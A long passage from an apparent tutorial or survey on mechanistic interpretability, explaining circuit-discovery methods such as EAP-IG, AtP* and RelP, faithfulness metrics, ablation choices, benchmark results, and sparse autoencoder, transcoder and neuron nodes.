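EAP-IG improved most clearly on EAP in subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small completes phrases like "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, and its circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the true patching effects and identified more of the few dozen most important edges, though they were not consistently closer to the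 true values. On the indirect-object task, measured by logit difference, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

Arora and colleagues point out that EAP-IG departs slightly from integrated gradients. As the embeddings move in equal steps, an activation deep in the model may barely change for several steps and then jump. EAP-IG averages the gradients and multiplies by the total change, so it gives the steps where the activation barely changed the same weight as the step where it jumped. An earlier method called conductance multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's change in that step. Another variant, by Marks and colleagues, moves the internal activation itself between its two values. This must be done separately at each layer, so the amount of computation grows with the model's depth.

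### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important nodes, and corrected for both in a method called AtP\*.

The first is saturated attention, a version of the flat gradient above. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.99, and patching the key at "Mary" would reduce the weight to 0.05. The softmax that produces the weights is almost flat near 0.99. Extrapolating from its slope there predicts a fall of about 0.07, when the true fall is 0.94. AtP\* avoids the extrapolation by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for what comes after:

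$$\text{estimate} = (A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial A}$$

Here $A$ is the head's vector of attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, many of the nodes that plain attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed attention a lot.

The other cause is cancellation. The gradient at a node is a sum over every route from that node to the output. Suppose a node raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the estimate for the indirect route is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01, and the node drops far down the ranking. This is likely to affect nodes with strong self-repair, because later layers mostly undo their direct effects.

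AtP\* handles cancellation with a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the −0.99, the estimate becomes 1.00, so the average is no longer close to zero. For one prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues examined the three Pythia-12B neurons with the worst misses that GradDrop corrected. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there was among indirect routes. GradDrop helps less when effects are averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

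Kramár and colleagues use all these estimates to choose which nodes to patch. The researcher actually patches the top-ranked nodes, which reveals any that scored too high. To check for nodes that scored too low, the researcher patches random subsets of the remaining nodes and calculates an upper bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. Nanda also presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and found that it worked decently for small activations such as head outputs but badly for the whole residual stream. This is partly because LayerNorm's divisor changes with the stream in a way that a linear approximation fits poorly. Nanda recommends treating the divisor as a constant.

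### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, extends this advice to the other nonlinear steps. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) took the rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes a network's output score backward over its parts. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at about the same time. The forward pass is unchanged, and the score is still a change in activation times a coefficient, but the coefficient comes from a backward pass that treats parts of the computation as constants.

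The rules also cover gated MLP blocks, which many recent models use. A neuron in such a block computes two weighted sums of its input, $g$ and $u$, passes $g$ through a nonlinear function called SiLU, and multiplies the result by $u$. SiLU multiplies $g$ by a number $\sigma(g)$ between 0 and 1.

| Step | Forward pass | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ | Hold the weights $A_{ij}$ constant |
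| Normalisation | $x / r(x)$ | Hold the divisor $r$ constant |
| SiLU | $g \cdot \sigma(g)$ | Hold $\sigma(g)$ constant |
| Gated product | $\text{SiLU}(g) \cdot u$ | Halve the gradient |

RelP's SiLU rule replaces the slope of the curve at a point with the slope of a line from the origin to that point. Applied to $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 3$, where the function's value is 1, the same rule gives a slope of 1/3. The estimate for a move from 3 to 0 is exactly right, without any averaging along a path, because the move ends at the origin. For a move from 3 to 2, RelP would predict a fall of 1/3, but the function doesn't change. The ordinary gradient at $x = 3$ is 0, so it correctly predicts no change.

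Attributions through a product need to be halved because both factors depend on the same input. For example, $h = x \cdot x$ equals 9 at $x = 3$, but its gradient there is 6, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives 18. Without halving, attributions would double every time a path went through a gated block. Arora and colleagues prove that with halving and a reference value of zero, the attributions to a block's inputs add up to its output.

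Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues found that RelP identified better circuits than integrated gradients in almost all settings. RelP takes one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten in their comparison.

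AtP\* is designed to estimate accurately how a patch changes where a head attends, while RelP leaves such changes out. RelP therefore gives no credit to a node that matters only because it changes where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit work largely in this way, so a low RelP score would be weak evidence that one of these heads is unimportant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that studying gradients in attention more closely could improve RelP.

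### Direct and total effects between nodes

A circuit also needs a number for each connection between two nodes. The difference between direct and total effects, which came up above for a node and the output, applies to any pair. Suppose neuron $s$ is in an early layer, $r$ in a middle layer and $t$ in a late layer. Raising $s$ by 1 raises $t$ by 0.5 directly. It also raises $r$ by 2, and each unit of $r$ raises $t$ by 0.3:

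$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial s} = \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{2 \times 0.3}_{\text{through } r} = 1.1$$

If the activation of $s$ is 4, its total effect on $t$ is 4.4 and its direct effect is 2. An ordinary backward pass from $t$ gives the total effect. To get the direct effect, the researcher stops the gradient at the MLP blocks between $s$ and $t$, so the backward pass treats their outputs as constants. This removes the route through $r$ and leaves a gradient of 0.5, which gives 2 when multiplied by the activation. With three MLP blocks in between, a route could pass through any of eight combinations of blocks, and stopping the gradient leaves only the one that skips all three.

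Direct effects are the natural choice for edges. The graph already shows the route through $r$ as two edges, $s \to r$ and $r \to t$, so an edge from $s$ to $t$ weighted by the total effect, 4.4, would count that route twice. Ameisen and colleagues also use direct effects in their attribution graphs, which connect learned features. The total effect is more useful for measuring a single node's importance to the output, because a node in the middle of a circuit may have no direct effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues let gradients flow through all MLP blocks when they score nodes and stop them when they score edges.

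"Direct" here means that the effect does not pass through another MLP neuron. It can still pass through attention heads, whose patterns RelP holds constant. In their path patching, Wang and colleagues instead froze the other heads and let MLP blocks respond, so edges in the two kinds of graph are not equivalent.

Arora and colleagues rescale each edge to show how much of the output flows along it. If $s$ accounts for 2 of $t$'s activation of 10, and $t$ has an attribution of 3 to the output, the edge from $s$ to $t$ gets a score of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and removing the weakest edges. Circuits with about 100,000 direct-effect edges had a faithfulness above 0.8. Scoring edges by total effects or by integrated gradients gave worse results.

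## How is a circuit scored, and can the score be trusted?

ACDC, EAP and RelP each produce a set of edges or nodes to keep. To test whether that set is a good circuit, researchers ablate part of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The score depends on the ablation method, the prompts and the size of the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Write $m(C)$ for the average logit difference when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit $C$. Let $M$ be the full model, $\bar{C}$ everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, so that $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference of the fully ablated model. Arora and colleagues use these standard definitions:

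$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Take the Colosseum prompt again, where the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" was 4, and ablate by patching in values from the Louvre prompt. Ablating everything gives the Louvre prompt's logit difference, −2. Suppose the circuit alone gives 2.8, and the model without the circuit gives −0.8:

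$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{2.8 + 2}{4 + 2} = 0.8, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{-0.8 + 2}{4 + 2} = 0.2$$

The circuit preserves 80% of the behaviour, and the rest of the model can still produce 20% of it. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better.

The two scores need not add up to 1. Suppose two heads form an OR gate and the circuit contains only one of them. Its faithfulness is 1, because the behaviour remains when the researcher ablates the other head. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because the behaviour remains when the researcher ablates the circuit instead. The completeness score can therefore reveal backups that the faithfulness score does not.

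Faithfulness can also go above 1, for example when a circuit leaves out heads that lower the right answer's score, and it falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the indirect-object circuit using a simpler ratio, $m(C)/m(M)$, with no baseline subtracted. That ratio would be 0.7 in the Colosseum example.

The full model has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a good score means little unless the circuit is also small. A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Checking every part takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually plot faithfulness against the number of edges or nodes, or take the smallest circuit that passes a threshold. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, adds edges until faithfulness reaches 85%.

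### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests which parts of the model matter, but not what information they carry. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed causal scrubbing, which tests both. A hypothesis about a model implies that some activations could take different values without affecting the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all these changes and checks whether the behaviour persists.

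One could test the hypothesis that the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name.

1. Pick another prompt in which the repeated name is in the same position but all the names are different.
2. Replace the S-inhibition heads' outputs with their outputs on that prompt.
3. Do the same for the other activations. Each replacement comes from a prompt that matches the original in whatever the hypothesis says the activation represents. If the hypothesis says an activation is irrelevant, any prompt will do.
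4. Measure the behaviour again.

The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to these heads predicts the effect of step 2. When the position stays the same but the name is replaced with an unrelated one, the predicted logit difference falls from 3.30 to 2.31, a loss of 30%. So the hypothesis is incomplete, because the heads also pass on some information about the name. An ordinary faithfulness test would not detect this, since it leaves the outputs of every head in the circuit unchanged.

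In *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research used the method to refine its accounts of induction in a small language model and of how another small model checks whether parentheses balance. The method is hard to apply to larger models because one head may affect the output along several paths, and each path may need its own replacement. The researcher therefore has to treat every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Most papers on circuits report faithfulness instead.

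### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed, for example, in whether they ablated nodes or edges and in which values they substituted. To see how much these differences matter, Miller and colleagues varied the original test of the indirect-object circuit. That test mean-ablated nodes and kept each head in the circuit only at the token positions where the circuit uses it.

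| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts, instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

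Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their claim. The median score in that test was well over 100%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns, however, that ablating whole nodes can inflate the score, because the circuit's components can still use connections that the search never identified. Neither edge ablation nor node ablation is reliably more lenient.

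Averaging before dividing can give a very different score from averaging after, because the full model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is small on some prompts. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1, dividing the averages gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. "Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models" averages the scores of single prompts, so its 85% threshold is not comparable with 85% under Arora and colleagues' formula.

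An average of either kind can hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They also found that it scored higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than when it came second. Rai and colleagues ran EAP on GPT-2 using only sentences where the repeated name came second. The resulting circuit scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on the others.

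The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues explain why ACDC recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers perfectly with zero ablation but not with counterfactual activations (resample ablation). In one of the models, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x", an edge carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes information that the model needs. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. The original comparison had counted it as part of the correct circuit under both. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit separately for each ablation and made all the algorithms work on edges, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered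 the circuits perfectly.

Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state exactly how they ablated, and that they test a circuit of edges by ablating edges. They argue that the remaining choices about ablation are part of defining the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name as the next word. If the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know only how the model selects the right name, mean ablation is the better fit. They also recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) breaks down the average by examining circuits separately on the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. In one set of 586 science questions, a Llama model got 122 wrong.

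### Statistical tests and random circuits

A faithfulness of 0.87 doesn't tell us how high a score we should expect from a good circuit, or from a random one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
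- **Independence.** After the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge does. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges at a time.

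They applied the tests to two circuits compiled into small transformers and to four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (years, as in "from 1517 to 15") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

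The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, and the other two come from much smaller models. The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit fails completely if it does even slightly worse than the model on every prompt. The minimality failures are more informative about the circuits, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. A pass can also be weak evidence. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless the data clearly contradict the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

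Shi and colleagues' more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. However, when ablation used counterfactual activations, ablating the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

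*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, makes the comparison with random circuits a routine part of scoring. It reports how many standard deviations a circuit's score lies above the average for random circuits:

$$z = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - \bar{y}_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, if random circuits average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a circuit that scores 0.30 has a $z$ of 4. It is clearly better than chance, even though it preserves less than a third of the behaviour.

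### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Search methods are hard to compare when each paper chooses its own tasks, ablations and circuit sizes. Mueller and colleagues standardized these choices in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions from the easy and challenge sets of the ARC dataset. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on it, and all ablations use counterfactual activations.

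For each method, the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. Two scores then summarise the curve. With $f(k)$ for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, they are the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

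A higher CPR is better, and the ideal CMD is 0. If faithfulness were 0.9 at every size, CPR would be 0.9 and CMD 0.1. If it were 1.5 at every size, CPR would rise to 1.5, but CMD would worsen to 0.5. CPR is therefore higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. It is useful for finding components that help with a task, while CMD is better suited to explaining what the model does.

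Both scores give little weight to small circuits, because half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. "Rethinking Circuit Evaluation" gives the formulas used in practice, which join the measured points with straight lines. Under these formulas, a method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 5% of the edges, and of 1 from 10% onwards, would get a CMD of 0.074, even though it failed to find any small circuit.

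*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which three teams submitted eight methods. Mondorf and colleagues had the strongest CPR scores. Their best method averages the edge scores from three versions of EAP and from edge pruning, which learns which edges to remove. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. They recomputed the EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, their CMD was worse than plain EAP's (0.45 against 0.09). Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. They did not compare running times, and many combinations of method and model have no result.

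RelP was not in the competition, but Arora and colleagues tested it on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks. These are the CMD scores, where lower is better:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
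| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP's average is level with EAP's, and ARC Challenge is the only task where it leads outright, though Arora and colleagues call it the best-performing method. They report only the best variant of RelP. RelP's large advantage in matching real patches on MLP outputs doesn't carry over to this benchmark, where the nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks.

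The newest comparison, in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), tests the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, against another recent one, Matryoshka Attribution. On the benchmark's public test data, Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, but JuntaLearner had the better CMD. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1. To address this, the paper splits CPR into the area below 1 and the area above it, so readers can see how much of a score is overshoot.

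Faithfulness can also be a poor guide for choosing between circuits from a single method. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a fourth method 30 times per task with different random seeds. When two circuits from the same method were the same size, the worse one sometimes had the higher faithfulness score. How often this happened depended on the ablation used for scoring.

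### How much circuits vary between samples and settings

A researcher who repeats a circuit search on slightly different data may get a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and measure its variance. They start with single edges in GPT-2 small, where the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean even with exact patching, and often larger than the mean with EAP.

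To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating sampling error. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared each pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

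Circuits from bootstrap samples had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have this index if they shared 72 edges. Overlap was higher for circuits from newly generated datasets (0.79) and from paraphrased prompts (0.80). A bootstrap sample contains less information than a new dataset of the same size because it repeats some prompts and leaves out roughly 37% of the originals. Circuits varied more in two Llama models with 1 billion parameters than in GPT-2 small.

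Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which activations they substituted. They found circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with three edges in common. Each circuit disagreed with the model's answer on about 20% of prompts. Overlaps were equally low on the indirect-object task, but they are less informative. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so a researcher would have rejected them regardless of overlap.

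Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, along with the variation in the circuit's error. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum average for calling a circuit stable, though the average for their own bootstrapped circuits is well below that. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and to show how the circuit changes as the counterfactual becomes less similar to the original prompt.

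The experiments cover only EAP and its variants. Other methods also average scores over a limited set of prompts and then apply a cutoff, so they probably have some of the same problem. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a few strong edges that appear every time and many weak ones that appear only sometimes would score badly, even if the strong edges accounted for most of the circuit's effect.

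## What should the nodes of a circuit be?

Most of the circuits in the last section consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. These nodes are convenient because they are already parts of the model and there are few of them (GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks). But they are too coarse for the question about Dallas. A trace might show that one MLP block in a middle layer matters to the answer "Austin". The same block contributes to almost everything else the model predicts, so we could not tell from its importance whether the model represented Texas.

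Researchers have mostly tried three finer kinds of node:

| Node | What it is | Extra training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or MLP block | A part of the architecture | None | One node does many jobs |
| MLP neuron | One hidden unit of an MLP block | None | May respond to several things |
| SAE feature | A learned direction in one activation | An SAE for each activation | Misses part of the activation |
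| Transcoder feature | A hidden unit of a network that imitates an MLP block | A transcoder for each block | Misses part of the block's output |

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation $x$, such as an MLP block's output at one token, in two steps:

1. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets negative results to zero. This gives one number $f_i(x)$ for each feature, which is the feature's activation.
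2. The decoder has a fixed direction $v_i$ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results, along with a constant $b$.

The sum is only approximately equal to $x$, so an error term $\epsilon$ makes up the difference:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\|\epsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

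The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, so most features end up at zero on any given token. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and larger errors. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. If the model stores many concepts in superposition and uses only a few at a time, a dictionary this large has room to give each concept its own direction.

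The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards reconstructing an activation from few features, whether or not the model computes with those features. Arora and colleagues list two known problems: a single concept can split into several features, and a specific feature can absorb cases that a more general one should cover. Reconstruction errors also matter, since they accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained.

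### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used SAE features as the nodes of circuits. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. Each activation is the exact sum of its SAE features and an error term, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Substituting this sum for the activation leaves the model's computation unchanged, and a researcher can then patch a single feature or take a gradient with respect to it. They estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients, kept the nodes with effects above a threshold, and did the same for edges. The error terms are nodes too, so the graph shows how much of the behaviour the features fail to explain.

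Marks and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in four sentence structures. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb has to agree with "athlete". A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison somewhat favours the feature circuit, because each of its error nodes is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and faithfulness fell to 0.21. This circuit contains features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, features that detect the boundaries of the clause between the subject and its verb, and features that promote matching verbs.

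A second experiment tested whether people could use such a circuit to repair a classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels did not distinguish profession from gender.

1. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations and traced a circuit of 67 features for its answers.
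2. They read the texts that most activated each feature and looked at the tokens it promoted. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as one that promotes language associated with women.
3. They set those 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.
4. Optionally, they trained the classifier again on the original data with the features still removed.

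In the results below, the gender column shows how well the classifier's answers predicted gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column is its accuracy on profession in the worst of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
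| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, the repaired classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no labels that separated gender from profession. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they gave up on having people choose which ones to remove. The neurons in the table are instead the ones that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. The neuron version did worse even with this extra information. The experiment was easier than a real audit in one respect, because Marks and colleagues had designed it and knew that gender was the signal to look for.

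### Transcoders

SAE features make poor nodes for circuits that pass through an MLP block. Suppose one SAE describes the block's input and another describes its output. An input feature usually affects many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the input feature's effect on an output feature depends on what else is in the input.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an input feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt may show that this feature activates a certain output feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate that output feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

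A transcoder replaces the MLP block instead of describing the activations on either side of it. Its architecture is that of an SAE, with an encoder, a decoder and far more features than the stream has dimensions:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Only the target differs. An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, and a transcoder learns to predict the MLP block's output from the block's input:

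$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i(x)|$$

The nonlinearity is now inside each feature. Between one transcoder feature and a feature in a later layer there is only the residual stream, which adds things up. Write $d_i$ for the direction that feature $i$ writes to the stream and $e_j$ for the direction that a later feature $j$ reads from it. Leaving aside normalisation, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is

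$$z_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation of feature $i$ depends on the prompt, but the weight $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same on every prompt, so a researcher can compute it without running the model. If the weight is 0.4, an activation of 5 in feature $i$ adds 2 to the input of feature $j$, and an activation of 1 adds 0.4. If the route passes through an attention head, the contribution also depends on the attention weight, which varies with the prompt.

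The same calculation works for the token embeddings. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest weights were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". This suggests that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones. The researchers did not need to look at any text that activated the feature to infer this.

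To check whether transcoder features are as interpretable as SAE features, Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M. They looked at the texts that most activated each feature without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to favour either kind.

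The weights are properties of the transcoder, so they describe the model only as far as the transcoder imitates it. Two features can also have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same prompt. MLP neurons have fixed input and output weights too, so the main argument for transcoder features is that they are supposed to be sparser and easier to interpret. Cross-layer transcoders, which the next section explains, let one feature write to several layers.

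### Neurons in subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they treated the outputs of an MLP block as its neurons, rather than its hidden units. The block multiplies its hidden units by a matrix to produce these outputs, so each output mixes contributions from all the hidden units. Each hidden unit, however, goes through its own nonlinear step, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual hidden units.

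Arora and colleagues repeated the subject–verb test in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four sentence structures, they used 300 pairs of prompts to choose the nodes and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. The two prompts in a pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They set everything outside the circuit to its mean, and SAE circuits could include error nodes.

When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, though circuits of SAE features were slightly smaller still. When they switched to RelP, about 200 hidden units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the remaining gap between hidden units and SAE features of the MLP outputs closed. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits of hidden units were again about as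 small as circuits of SAE features. Quadrupling the number of SAE features in the smaller model made little difference.

So a circuit of SAE features does not need fewer nodes than a circuit of neurons for this task, but the task is narrow. When two prompts differ only in grammatical number, setting the neurons outside the circuit to their mean preserves almost everything else about the sentence. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, and the model needs many more to predict that the next word is a verb.

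Some neurons in these circuits are easy to describe. One responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A later section covers the circuit of neurons that Arora and colleagues traced for state capitals.

### The dispute over describing neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the much broader claim that most neurons in modern language models are interpretable as they are. The evidence includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Because a neuron can have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, the audit counted these two "poles" separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, often with small related offshoots; about 7% have two related roles; and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

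These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, so Cammarata treats them as a rough guide. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The proposed explanation for such mixtures is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final responses might call it polysemantic, even though its history is understandable.

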